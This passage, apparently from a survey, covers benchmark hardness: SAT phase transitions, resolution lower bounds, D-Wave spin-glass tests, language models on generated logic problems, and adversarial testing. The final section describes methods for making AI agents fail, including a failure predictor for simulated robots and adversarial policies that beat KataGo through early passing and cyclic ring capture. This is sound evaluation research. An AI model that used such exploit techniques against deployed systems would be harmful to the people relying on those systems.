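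The choice of solver matters at least as much. WalkSAT starts from a random assignment and repeatedly flips a variable in an unsatisfied clause. In the 1990s, Davis-Putnam solvers were impractically slow on many threshold formulas with much more than 400 variables. WalkSAT solved about half of a set of formulas with 2,000 variables and 8,480 clauses, in about an hour each. Roughly half of such formulas are satisfiable, so it probably solved most of those that had a solution. But WalkSAT can never show that a formula is unsatisfiable, and Cook and Mitchell note that it is fairly easy to construct satisfiable formulas that defeat any given solver of this type.

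Theory also shows that some distribution of 3-SAT formulas is as hard on average as any NP problem under any distribution whose probabilities a program can compute efficiently. The known examples are artificial, because they come from translating another problem into 3-SAT. Cook and Mitchell report a proof by Makowsky and Sharell that, under a standard assumption, no distribution that treats a variable and its negation alike can have this property through deterministic reductions. This result applies to all the random formulas described so far.

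### Exceptionally hard formulas in the easy region

Gent and Walsh (1994), in *Easy problems are sometimes hard*, looked more closely at the ratios where most formulas are trivial, recording both the median formula and the one that took the most search at each ratio. Most of their experiments used the "constant probability" model, in which each variable and each negated variable enters a clause with a fixed probability, so clauses vary in length. They discarded clauses with fewer than two entries. Researchers had considered this model easy, and the median formula was indeed easy to solve.

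| Formulas | Number tested at each ratio | Most branches where the median peaked | Most branches in the "easy" region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant probability, 100 variables | 1,000 | 623 (ratio 4.0) | 9,471 (ratio 2.6) |
| Constant probability, 150 variables | 1,000 | 8,982 (ratio 3.8) | 981,018 (ratio 2.6) |
| Constant probability, 250 variables, better solver | 5,000 | 576 (ratio 3.8) | 907,614 (ratio 2.6) |
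| Random 3-SAT, 50 variables, simpler solver | 100,000 | 1,238 (ratio 4.5) | 98,996 (ratio 2.0) |

In each row, the hardest formula in the easy region took at least 15 times as much computation as the hardest one where the median peaked, and in the third row it took over 1,500 times as much. More than 99% of the formulas at those easy ratios were satisfiable. With a simpler solver, one formula with 100 variables took 350 million branches and about a week of computing, more than the same solver needed for a thousand threshold 3-SAT formulas of the same size combined.

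The last row shows how easily a sample can miss such a formula. Gent and Walsh tested 100,000 random 3-SAT formulas at each ratio, and even the tenth hardest behaved nothing like the worst. If one formula in 100,000 is exceptionally hard, a test on 1,000 formulas will include no such formula 99% of the time. Another of their papers, *The Hardest Random SAT Problems* (1994), reports similar regions of very variable difficulty in several other classes of formula, including translated graph-colouring problems.

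Crawford and Auton then searched for such formulas with Tableau, which chooses its branching variables much more carefully. They tested a million 3-SAT formulas with 200 variables at each of several ratios from 1.8 to 3.0. The hardest was many times easier than the easiest unsatisfiable formula they had found near the threshold. By the rule of three, finding no exceptionally hard formulas in a million gives 95% confidence that they make up fewer than about 3 in a million at that ratio for Tableau. Crawford and Auton concluded that poor variable choices had caused the huge searches, though they allowed that hard cases might reappear in larger formulas.

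Gent and Walsh found evidence for the same cause. In the formula that took a week, the solver's first choice led to a part of the search with no solutions, and it spent all but one of its 350 million branches there. They then reordered the formula's clauses and renamed its variables, which doesn't change its logic. In more than half of the reshuffled versions, the solver found a solution on its first branch. Proving that the unsolvable part had no solutions could take only two branches, but the solver rarely found that proof.

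So the difficulty depended on both the formula and the order in which the solver read it. The better solver in the third row of the table, which used a well-regarded rule for choosing variables, reduced this difficulty but did not remove it.

Carla Gomes, Bart Selman and colleagues later described this behaviour statistically. They made a solver's choices partly random, ran it many times on the same instance, and found that its running times had a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a run longer than t steps shrinks only like a power of t. If that chance is 1/t, for example, half of all runs finish within 2 steps, but the mean is infinite, so the average running time tends to rise as more runs are sampled.

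The account also suggests stopping a run that takes too long and starting again with new random choices. In the example, a run has a 10% chance of lasting more than 10 steps. The chance that five attempts of 10 steps each all fail is 1 in 100,000, whereas a single uninterrupted run has a 1 in 50 chance of lasting more than 50 steps. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (Horvitz, Ruan and Gomes, 2001) describes models that predict a solver's running time, which could help decide when to stop a run. Restarting works only when most orders of choices lead to a quick answer, and for some formulas no order does.

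### Formulas with no short proof

Resolution is a rule for combining two clauses, so that "x or A" and "not x or B" give "A or B". If repeated use of the rule produces an empty clause, the formula is unsatisfiable. When a Davis-Putnam solver finishes an unsatisfiable formula, its search amounts to a resolution proof. *On the Complexity of Unsatisfiability Proofs for Random k-CNF* explains that the length of the shortest such proof therefore sets a minimum running time for every solver of this type, even with clever choices and restarts.

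The best-known formulas with only long resolution proofs express the pigeonhole principle, that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes with one pigeon to a hole. There is a variable for each pigeon and hole, which is true if that pigeon is in that hole. For four pigeons and three holes, the formula has:

- 12 variables
- 4 clauses requiring each pigeon to have a hole
- 18 clauses forbidding two pigeons to share one

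Obviously, n + 1 pigeons cannot each have their own hole when there are only n holes, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that resolution proofs of this fact grow exponentially with n. A method that can count avoids this growth. It sums over the pigeons to get at least n + 1 placements and over the holes to get at most n, which is a contradiction.

Grigori Tseitin's formulas are built from graphs, with one variable for each edge. Each vertex has a label, odd or even, and the number of true edges at the vertex must match it. Every true edge touches two vertices, so adding up these numbers over all vertices always gives an even total. The formula is therefore unsatisfiable if an odd number of vertices are labelled odd. When the graph is an expander, a sparse graph in which every group of up to half the vertices has many edges to the rest, resolution proofs again grow exponentially. Alasdair Urquhart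 proved this kind of bound in 1987. The same formulas can be shown unsatisfiable very quickly with ordinary algebra on odd and even numbers.

A random 3-SAT generator practically never produces a Tseitin formula. A Tseitin formula built on a graph with 100 vertices and three edges per vertex has 150 variables and 400 clauses, four for each vertex, which gives a ratio of 2.67 clauses per variable. A random formula with these dimensions is almost always satisfiable and easy. To be a Tseitin formula, its 400 clauses would have to fall into 100 groups of four, each on a single set of three variables, and the chance of that is roughly 1 in 10^1,150. A solver could pass any feasible number of random tests at this ratio and still fail on a textbook example such as a Tseitin formula.

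Random formulas can also lack short proofs. Cook and Mitchell report a theorem by Chvátal and Szemerédi that, at any fixed ratio high enough for nearly all formulas to be unsatisfiable, random 3-SAT formulas almost always require exponentially long resolution proofs. But the exponent can be small. At a ratio of 10, Crawford and Auton found that the size of Tableau's search doubled only about every 68 variables. With 300 variables, Tableau needed 24 branch points on average, against about 44,600 near the threshold. Exponential growth therefore doesn't guarantee that formulas of the size people test are hard.

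These bounds apply only to unsatisfiable formulas. For satisfiable ones, a tester would like to generate hard formulas together with their solutions. Cook and Mitchell credit Russell Impagliazzo with pointing out that this is equivalent to constructing a one-way function. The signature-based backdoors also require one-way functions. Cook and Mitchell suggest multiplying two random primes and encoding the task of recovering them as a formula. The formula's difficulty would then rest on the well-studied belief that factoring is hard.

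### The quantum annealing benchmark

In the 2010s, several research teams used a random benchmark to test whether quantum annealers, built by the Canadian company D-Wave Systems, were faster than ordinary computers. A quantum annealer searches for the lowest-energy state of a network of quantum bits, or qubits. The hope was that quantum effects would let it tunnel through energy barriers that an ordinary method has to climb over. The natural comparison was simulated annealing, a program that imitates slow cooling by making random changes and accepting bad ones less often as it runs.

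The test problem was the spin glass, a model from physics. Each spin is +1 or −1, and a coupling between two spins lowers the energy either when they are equal or when they differ. If three spins are all connected by couplings that favour different values, two of the three must still be equal, so at least one coupling is unsatisfied. With hundreds of spins, such conflicts make it hard to find the ground state, the arrangement with the lowest energy. On Chimera, the D-Wave machine's network, finding it is NP-hard in the worst case.

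Researchers tested D-Wave machines on instances with random couplings between connected qubits, which let them use as many of the qubits as possible. In *Defining and detecting quantum speedup*, Rønnow, Wang and colleagues (2014) ran such instances on a D-Wave Two with up to 503 qubits. They found no evidence of a quantum speedup over the data as a whole and inconclusive results on subsets, and noted that other kinds of problem might behave differently.

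Katzgraber, Hamze and Andrist (2014) argued in *Glassy Chimeras Could Be Blind to Quantum Speedup* that these instances were a poor test. In computer simulations of up to 1,152 spins, they found that a random spin glass on Chimera freezes into its disordered state only at absolute zero. On other networks, such as a three-dimensional grid, it freezes at a higher temperature, and energy barriers then grow as the system cools or gets larger. On Chimera, the energy landscape probably stays simple until very close to the ground state, so simulated annealing would do well on typical instances and tunnelling would have few barriers to get through.

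Although the problem is NP-hard on Chimera and hard instances exist, Katzgraber and colleagues thought that few of the random ones were hard. Their argument plausibly explains the missing speedup but doesn't show that the machine would show a speedup on harder problems. The paper also mentions hardware noise as a possible cause of the machine's results. One coauthor, Hamze, worked for D-Wave, which had an interest in finding fault with the test.

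Katzgraber, Hamze and colleagues (2015), in *Seeking Quantum Speedup through Spin Glasses*, identified a further weakness in instances whose couplings can only be +1 or −1. The influences on a spin often cancel out, and the spin can then point either way without changing the energy. Each such spin doubles the number of ground states, just as a free variable doubles the number of solutions to a formula. With so many ground states, a solver that restarts many times has a good chance of finding one.

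To make harder instances, they did the following:

1. They drew couplings from ±8, ±13, ±19 and ±28 (divided by 28), which makes exact cancellation less likely.
2. They simulated 100,000 random instances and sorted them by signs of tall barriers in the energy landscape, separating thick barriers from thin ones.
3. They kept the instances for which they could find only one ground state, which left about 2,500.

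Katzgraber and colleagues first tuned simulated annealing to match the D-Wave machine on the old instances, which had couplings of ±1. On the new instances, average success rates fell by about a factor of ten, and simulated annealing beat the machine in every class. The machine's median success rate on the hardest classes was zero. The machine did better when barriers were thin than when they were thick, while simulated annealing did equally well on both. The old benchmark could not have shown this difference. It is what we would expect if the machine used tunnelling, but they said it needed much more careful study.

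Another approach is to build an instance around a solution chosen in advance. Hen, Job and colleagues (2015), in *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions*, built such instances with adjustable difficulty. They found no quantum speedup on their hardest problems but could not rule one out on some easier ones. Katzgraber and colleagues found some instances of this type easier than the random ones with couplings of ±1.

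*Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances* (Marshall, Martin-Mayor and Hen, 2016) describes a program that searches for hard instances instead of sampling them. It starts with a random instance, then repeatedly flips the sign of one coupling and times a fast solver on the result. The program keeps the change if the solver takes longer and usually undoes it otherwise. In one run, 20 accepted changes made an instance about 25 times slower to solve. The hardest instance found took the solver 6 seconds, about 250 times as long as a typical random one.

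The instances were also hard for methods that the search had not used. Marshall and colleagues took 100 of their hardest and measured how long a different algorithm, parallel tempering, needed to explore each one properly. It needed more than 10 million steps for 32 of them, compared with only about 2 in 10,000 random instances. Fourteen needed more than 50 million, and finding that many by random sampling would have required generating over two million instances. The D-Wave machine failed to solve about three quarters of the 100 even once in roughly 650,000 attempts each.

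Problems that people design to be hard can still be easy for a particular algorithm. Denchev and colleagues, and King and colleagues at D-Wave, built structured problems on which D-Wave's machine did impressively well against several common classical programs. Mandrà, Katzgraber and Thomas (2017), in *The pitfalls of planar spin-glass benchmarks*, noticed that the underlying networks were planar, meaning they could be drawn on paper with no lines crossing. A known algorithm, minimum-weight perfect matching, solves such problems exactly in polynomial time. On King and colleagues' problems, the machine was faster at small sizes, but its running time grew exponentially. By twice the largest size that fitted on the chip, the matching algorithm was about a thousand times faster. Mandrà and colleagues proposed test problems on a non-planar network, where this exact method does not apply.

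## Language models tested on generated logic problems

A language model can read a 3-SAT formula as text and write out an answer without searching the way a solver does, so the formulas that take a solver the most work may not be the ones a language model gets wrong most often. Three studies published between April 2025 and July 2026 address this question and seem at first to contradict one another. All the models they tested are older than the strongest ones available in late 2026.

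### Ten variables and a dip at the threshold

Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2025), in *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?*, gave five language models about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. The formulas had 1 to 11 clauses per variable, a range over which random formulas go from almost always having a solution to almost never having one. A conventional solver, MiniSat, supplied the correct answers.

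One version of the test turned the formula into a puzzle about ordering food, in which each variable is a dish and each clause is a person. For example, Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, so he is happy if the order includes nachos or ratatouille, or if it leaves out pie. The model had to list which dishes to order and which to leave out so that everyone is happy, or return two empty lists if no such order exists. In the other version, the model was given the formula as lists of numbers.

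GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did well far from the threshold, where formulas are also easy for solvers. Near the threshold, their accuracy fell to about 10%, and worked examples in the prompt did not help. The fifth model, DeepSeek R1, is a reasoning model, which writes out a long series of steps before answering. It was more accurate near the threshold than the other models were in the easy regions.

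Hazra and colleagues read samples of the models' intermediate text. R1 tried a value for a variable, worked out what followed, and went back when it reached a contradiction, much as a Davis-Putnam solver does, whereas GPT-4o made one choice after another and never went back. R1 still made mistakes, sometimes stopping before it had covered every branch, considering only 47 of 48 clauses, or treating a variable as fixed after undoing that choice. Hazra and colleagues concluded that R1 showed signs of having learned the underlying reasoning, and that the other models relied on statistical patterns.

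All of these formulas are easy for a solver. Ten variables have 1,024 possible assignments, and a program can try them all in a fraction of a second. The exponential growth that makes threshold formulas slow to solve has little effect at this size, so something else probably made these formulas hard for GPT-4o.

One possible explanation is the number of solutions. With 10 variables and 20 clauses, the expected number of solutions is 1,024 × (7/8)^20, or about 71. With 43 clauses, close to the threshold, it is about 3. A model that makes plausible guesses has a much better chance with 71 solutions than with 3. The data fit this explanation, since the four weaker models did better on formulas with more solutions, while R1's accuracy did not depend on the number. *SATURN* (2025), which describes a way to train language models on generated formulas, also estimates difficulty from the expected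 number of solutions, on the grounds that language models hardly show the phase transitions seen in solvers.

### When one answer is nearly always right

In *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs*, Zhang, Chen and Chen (2026) tested 12 models on larger formulas. They generated 320 random formulas, each with 75 variables, at each of five ratios from 3.5 to 5.5. They prompted the models to say whether each formula was satisfiable and, if so, to give a value for each variable.

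Most models scored at or near 100% at a ratio of 3.5. At 5.0 and above, most fell towards zero, although GPT-5 and o1 stayed well above the rest. Accuracy kept falling above the threshold, whereas Hazra's four weaker models had recovered there.

Most of the models answered "satisfiable" to nearly every formula, which explains most of this pattern. Every formula at 3.5 was satisfiable, so a program that always printed "satisfiable" would have scored 100% there. At 5.5, where practically no formula has a solution, it would have scored about zero.

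A perfect score on a random sample does not rule out systematic failure. By the rule of three, 320 correct answers out of 320 give 95% confidence that the failure rate on such formulas is below about 1%. That bound would also be valid for a program that answers "satisfiable" without reading the formula. The program fails on every unsatisfiable formula, but at this ratio a random sample rarely contains one.

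Other tests have found the same bias. In *The Tell-Tale Trace* (2026), Llama3-70B was right on 53% of satisfiable formulas and 16% of unsatisfiable ones, and it called 80% of the unsatisfiable ones satisfiable. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2-SAT, in which every clause has two options and a fast algorithm exists. Llama 3.3 70B answered "satisfiable" for 88% of the unsatisfiable formulas. Not every model has this bias. In Zhang's test, o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the models closest to it in overall performance.

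One remedy is to sample near the threshold, where about half the formulas have a solution and always giving the same answer scores only about 50%. Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) did this in *Natural Language Satisfiability* for puzzles written in English. They used only settings at which 35% to 65% of random puzzles were satisfiable, and called sampling uniformly over all settings "a poor test of a system's grasp of logical principles".

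Zhang and colleagues tested models on rare random formulas. They generated formulas with 3.5 to 4.0 clauses per variable and kept only the unsatisfiable ones, until they had 70 at each of 13 sizes between 5 and 140 variables. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, dropping sharply from 25 variables onwards. General-purpose models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost entirely on the larger formulas, while the accuracy of reasoning models declined more slowly.

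So a model could look nearly perfect on the generator's raw output but nearly useless on the same output after a simple filter. The evaluators could filter the formulas because they knew that the property that mattered was having no solution, which a solver could check. Unlike people who build a benchmark from known model errors, they did not need to know which formulas the models got wrong.

### Pairs that differ by one edit

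Zhang and colleagues also turned each unsatisfiable formula into a satisfiable one with a single edit. They tried three kinds of edit in turn, stopping when MiniSat found a solution:

1. Reverse one entry in a clause, for example from "x" to "not x".
2. Replace one entry with a different variable.
3. Delete one clause.

The two formulas in a pair have nearly the same length and ratio, so neither feature helps a model tell them apart. A model is also unlikely to guess a solution to the satisfiable formula. The original formula had no solutions, so every solution to the edited one must violate the original version of the clause that was changed or removed.

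The Accurate Differentiation Rate, or ADR, is the share of pairs for which the model gives the right verdict on both formulas. Let r_S be the model's accuracy on the satisfiable formulas and r_U its accuracy on the unsatisfiable ones. Then

max(0, r_S + r_U − 1) ≤ ADR ≤ min(r_S, r_U)

ADR is lowest when the model's errors fall in different pairs, and highest when as many errors as possible share a pair. Four simple strategies show how ADR differs from accuracy on random formulas with 75 variables.

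| Strategy | Accuracy at ratio 3.5 | Accuracy at the threshold | Accuracy at ratio 5.5 | ADR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "satisfiable" | about 100% | about 50% | about 0% | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Judge by the ratio alone | about 100% | about 50% | about 100% | about 0 |
| Search every branch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1 |

GPT-5 had an ADR of 0.79 (55 of 70 pairs) on formulas with 25 variables. By the inequality, its ordinary accuracy was between 79% and 89%. Models not designed for reasoning typically had an ADR below 0.2 and an accuracy of about 50% at this size.

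With 50 variables, GPT-5's ADR was 0.35, but only about a fifth of its runs finished before the time limit. The 0.35 must describe finished runs only, because a pair counts as correct only if both runs finish, and scoring unfinished runs as wrong would have kept the ADR to about 0.2 or less. If Zhang and colleagues used the usual 70 pairs, at most 14 pairs had two answers, and about 5 correct pairs out of 14 give a 95% interval from roughly 13% to 65%. Counting unfinished pairs as failures would put the ADR at about 0.07 or lower. The 0.35, which Zhang and colleagues left off their chart, is therefore poor evidence of how well GPT-5 reasons about such formulas and better evidence that it could seldom finish them in the time allowed.

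They argue that ADR reveals weaknesses that accuracy hides. In a graph-colouring test, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 0.77 but an ADR of only 0.60. However, if errors on the two members of a pair were independent, an accuracy of 0.77 would give an ADR of about 0.77 × 0.77 = 0.59, so nearly all of that drop comes from requiring two right answers instead of one. Reporting r_S and r_U separately would also expose a model that always answers "satisfiable", because it would score 100% on r_S and 0% on r_U. The matched pairs probably matter more than the formula for scoring them, since they remove the clues a model could use instead of reasoning.

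ADR is still an average over randomly generated pairs, so a high value does not bound the worst case either.

### Equal density, different cost to the solver

On random formulas, the ratio of clauses to variables and the solver's workload change together, so a model that fails near the threshold might be responding to either. In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) separated the two with Tseitin formulas, which are unsatisfiable formulas built from odd and even labels on a network. Verma built some on expander networks, for which every resolution proof is exponentially long, and others on ladder networks (two rails joined by rungs), for which short proofs exist. Both kinds have about 2.67 clauses per variable and at most three literals per clause.

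With about 60 variables, the solver Glucose ran into 51 times as many contradictions on the expander formulas as on the ladder formulas. Five other solvers also found the expander formulas harder. If difficulty carried over from solvers to language models, the models would do better on the ladder formulas.

Verma gave three models the same 243 formulas and asked only for a verdict. The table shows the share of correct verdicts on 60 formulas of each kind. The gap is the ladder score minus the expander score, calculated before rounding.

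| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expander (harder for solvers) | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder (easier for solvers) | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Gap | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |
| Random unsatisfiable, ratio about 6 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Random satisfiable, ratio about 3 | 92% | 100% | 38% |

Two of the three models showed a gap in the predicted direction, and the third showed a clear gap in the opposite direction. Across all three models, the gap was 1.7 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Among all the unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right on those that took the solver more work.

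The random unsatisfiable formulas at a ratio of about 6 were the easiest unsatisfiable formulas for Glucose, but Llama 4 got all of them wrong. An evaluator who used solver difficulty to look for Llama 4's worst cases would have chosen the expander formulas, yet the model did better on those than on any other large set of unsatisfiable formulas in the test.

Verma tested the models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because their accuracy on larger ones was too low to measure differences. The 51-fold gap in the solver's workload appears only near 60 variables. Up to 24 variables, the workload differed by a factor of only about 3.5, and a larger difference might have had a clearer effect on the models. Models asked only for a verdict can also score by guessing.

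Solvers and models seem to have more similar difficulties when the test demands a proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found Tseitin formulas hard for both. These formulas consist of many small clauses, with no hint that together they express parity (odd or even) conditions. The result agrees with Verma on one point, that a model may answer "unsatisfiable" correctly without being able to show why.

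### The same formula in different words

Verma's second experiment used five pigeonhole formulas, with three to seven holes. Verma made 15 new versions of each by renaming the variables and shuffling the clauses and the entries within them. These changes do not affect the correct answer or the length of the shortest proof.

Llama 3.3 gave the right verdict on all five originals but on only 6.7% of the new versions. Llama 4 was wrong on nearly every version, original or new, so its score hardly changed.

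Llama 3.3 may have learned to recognise the standard layout of a pigeonhole formula. In a separate test, it wrongly called 18.8% of satisfiable formulas with a pigeonhole-like layout unsatisfiable, compared with 2.1% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and ratio. Verma does not draw this conclusion, because the effect was smaller than the experiment's threshold and Llama 4 barely showed it. Five base formulas are also a small sample. But a drop from 100% to 6.7% would be unlikely if a model had reached its original answers by reasoning about the clauses.

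The worst case for a language model depends on what counts as an instance. The formula for four pigeons and three holes has 12 variables, which can be numbered in 479 million ways, and 22 clauses, which can be ordered in about 10^21 ways. These versions all state the same logical problem, but a language model receives a different text for each, so testing only the textbook version covers just one of those texts.

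Self-correction by random relabelling and majority vote would not work for Llama 3.3. The model answers a relabelled problem correctly about 7% of the time, so the majority answer would almost always be wrong.

The wording of a problem also affects accuracy. Es-sebbani and colleagues turned 2-SAT formulas into English in two ways. The first used a fixed sentence pattern to express each clause in one of six settings, such as locked doors or two sports teams, and accuracy was similar across the settings. In the second, a language model rewrote each clause as a short passage of a spy, heist or detective story, and an automated check confirmed that the logic was unchanged. Accuracy fell by about 25 points. Shuffling the clauses also changed the results, improving them for one family of formulas.

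They also checked whether a model that answered "satisfiable" could supply a solution. On one family of satisfiable formulas with 50 clauses, GPT-OSS-120B gave the right verdict every time but a valid solution only 8.3% of the time.

GPT-5 was also sensitive to the form of a problem. Zhang and colleagues translated their paired formulas into vertex-cover problems, which ask whether a limited number of points in a network can touch every connection. Each translated problem has the same answer as the original formula, yet GPT-5's ADR at 25 variables fell from 0.79 to about 0.27. Part of the fall may be due to length, since the usual translation creates two points for each variable and three for each clause, making the problem much longer.

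### Why the studies disagree

Hazra and colleagues found that accuracy was lowest near the threshold, while Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy kept falling beyond that point. Verma found no consistent link between accuracy and solver difficulty. The studies differed in the models they used, the size of the formulas, the form of the answer and the amount of text the models could write.

At a ratio of 5.5 clauses per variable, a formula with 10 variables has 55 clauses and one with 75 variables has about 412. A solver can handle both easily because it checks hundreds of clauses in microseconds. A language model has to write out its steps, and at each branch of the search it must go back over a long list of clauses without missing any. Formulas above the threshold are therefore easy for a solver at almost any size that people test, but they may be easy for a language model only when they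 are tiny.

The answer format affects which shortcuts score points. In Hazra's test, two empty lists meant "no solution", but a model could also return them without solving the formula. Hazra and colleagues describe models that called a formula unsatisfiable merely because it looked too complex. Long formulas are usually unsatisfiable, so this answer was often correct above the threshold. In Zhang's test, the usual default was "satisfiable", which is usually wrong above the threshold. The same inability to solve the formulas could thus produce a dip in accuracy in Hazra's study and a steady decline in Zhang's.

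A model could produce Hazra's dip by judging from the ratio alone, as the table of strategies shows. Verma makes the same objection to tests near the threshold, and Hazra and colleagues suggest that the weaker models may use length as a cue. Such shortcuts cannot be the whole explanation, since every model except R1 struggled to recognise unsatisfiable formulas in a yes-or-no version of Hazra's test. R1's results are harder to explain by shortcuts because it had to produce valid solutions, and it did so about equally well whether a formula had many or few.

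Output limits reduce accuracy most on unsatisfiable formulas. A model can stop as soon as it finds a solution, but to show that none exists it has to rule out every branch. Verma ran a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On random unsatisfiable formulas, all 28 of its readable answers reached the limit and its accuracy was 3.6%, while it got every satisfiable formula right. Verma excluded another model, gpt-oss-120b, from the main results because it gave no readable verdict on 78% of the formulas. Hazra's limits ranged from 8,000 tokens for some models to 32,000 for R1's reasoning, so R1's advantage may be partly due to its higher limit.

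Whether an unfinished answer counts as a failure depends on what the evaluator wants to certify. If a company deploys the model with the same time limit as in the test, its customers will get unfinished answers too, so these belong in the failure rate. But they are weak evidence about what the model could do with more time.

These differences account for much of the disagreement, and they also weaken the case for predicting a model's failures from solver difficulty. Solver difficulty may still matter, but Verma's small formulas show that it is an unreliable guide, since a model's accuracy can depend more on whether a solution exists, how the variables are labelled and the token limit for the answer. Models also differ in which problems they fail, as the expander and ladder scores of Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 show.

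### What is known about newer models

The accuracies in these studies are out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably solve many of the formulas that GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 got wrong, but there seem to be no published results for them on random 3-SAT. The evidence on somewhat newer models comes from related tasks.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine kinds of generated puzzle, one of them satisfiability. Accuracy was high on small puzzles and dropped abruptly beyond a certain size, often by more than 50%. Good performance on one kind of puzzle did not carry over to others.

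*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) tested whether models including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 could follow several instructions in a single answer. Success collapsed at five or six instructions, even when the models could follow each one alone 70% to 85% of the time. Multiplying the probabilities predicts a similar drop. A model that follows each instruction independently with probability 0.8 would follow all five 33% of the time and all six 26%. Some reasoning models also lost points because they used up their output allowance or left out the final-answer tags.

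The closest evidence on a model from late 2026 is ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, and it wrote down each game's rules in a compact logical notation of its own. This suggests that it handles constraints much better than the earlier models did, but the games are not random formulas, and a comparison with the median tester gives little information about the levels on which the model did worst.

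Scores on the same benchmark can also depend heavily on the test's settings. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* reports that the model's score tripled when the software around it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the example supports the suspicion that some of the collapses in the formula studies came from time and token limits.

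A current model can also write or call a solver instead of doing the search itself. Hazra and colleagues tried a simple form of this in 2025. GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the food puzzle into a formula, which MiniSat then solved, and accuracy was close to 100% at every ratio. The puzzles followed a fixed template, which made them easier to translate than problems in ordinary prose. The worst cases for such a system are problems that the model translates wrongly and formulas that are too hard for the solver, such as large pigeonhole and Tseitin formulas. The solver's hardness map is useful again for the second kind of failure, but finding the first kind still requires testing the language model.

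## Sampled tests and adversarial search compared

Solver difficulty is a poor guide to where a language model fails, so evaluators have to search for failures on the model itself. A few research teams have tested the same system under both ordinary conditions and conditions chosen to make it fail. The systems included simulated robots, a Go program and language models, and they usually performed much worse under the conditions chosen to make them fail.

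### Simulated agents that rarely failed

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, studied agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward. One kind of agent controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if it fell over. The other drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall. An instance was a starting condition (the position of the humanoid's joints or the shape of the track) that the researchers could draw at random from a fixed distribution.

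The median humanoid agent fell about once in 110,000 random episodes. A test of 10,000 episodes would therefore have had no falls 91% of the time. A tester would have needed about 330,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall, more than the agent had used in training.

The guided search worked as follows:

1. Collect the records of earlier versions of the agent from its training, when it failed far more often.
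2. Train a small neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure from the starting condition.
3. Draw a batch of random starting conditions and run the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted probability.
4. Repeat with a new batch until the agent fails.

This search needed a median of 33 episodes to make a humanoid agent fall. For the driving agents, it needed 5 episodes, compared with 1,000 for random testing. Across five agents of each kind, the median speed-up was 3,100 times for the humanoid and 198 times for the car. Random testing took an expected 77 hours to find a fall, while the search took 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

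The 33 episodes also give a lower bound on the worst-case failure probability. If the search causes a fall once in 33 episodes, the starting conditions it picks have an average failure probability of about 3%, so the worst of them must have at least that probability of failure. The same agent's failure rate on random starting conditions was more than 3,000 times lower.

The method assumes that the finished agent fails in ways related to its earlier failures, and Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that it would not be enough otherwise. They also tried a simpler search that reran the finished agent on every starting condition that had made it fail during training. This often found failures faster than random testing, but it found none for one humanoid agent, which had learned to handle all of its recorded failures and could still fall from other starting conditions.

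### A Go program that loses to a weak player

These agents had modest abilities, and greater skill might have closed the gap between average and worst case. The board game Go is a good test of that idea because programs play it far better than any person. Two players take turns placing stones, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned by playing against itself. Before each move it explores possible continuations, and users measure the amount of exploration in "visits".

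Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. This adversary could make only legal moves. It could run KataGo's neural network on any position to help predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. It trained against weak early versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally the strongest version with increasing amounts of search.

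The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without exploration, after training with 0.13% of the computing power that KataGo had used. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. After the researchers added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, this adversary lost its next 1,000 games.

They repeated the attack on the patched program, and the new adversary found a different weakness. It got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

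This "cyclic" adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at that setting. At 10 million visits, which can take more than an hour per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

The adversary is a poor Go player, and amateurs beat it. It wins against KataGo by exploiting one weakness. People had used KataGo as a sparring partner and analysis tool since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited this weakness before. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the technique from the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. The expert even won after giving the bot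 nine extra stones at the start, which is an enormous advantage.

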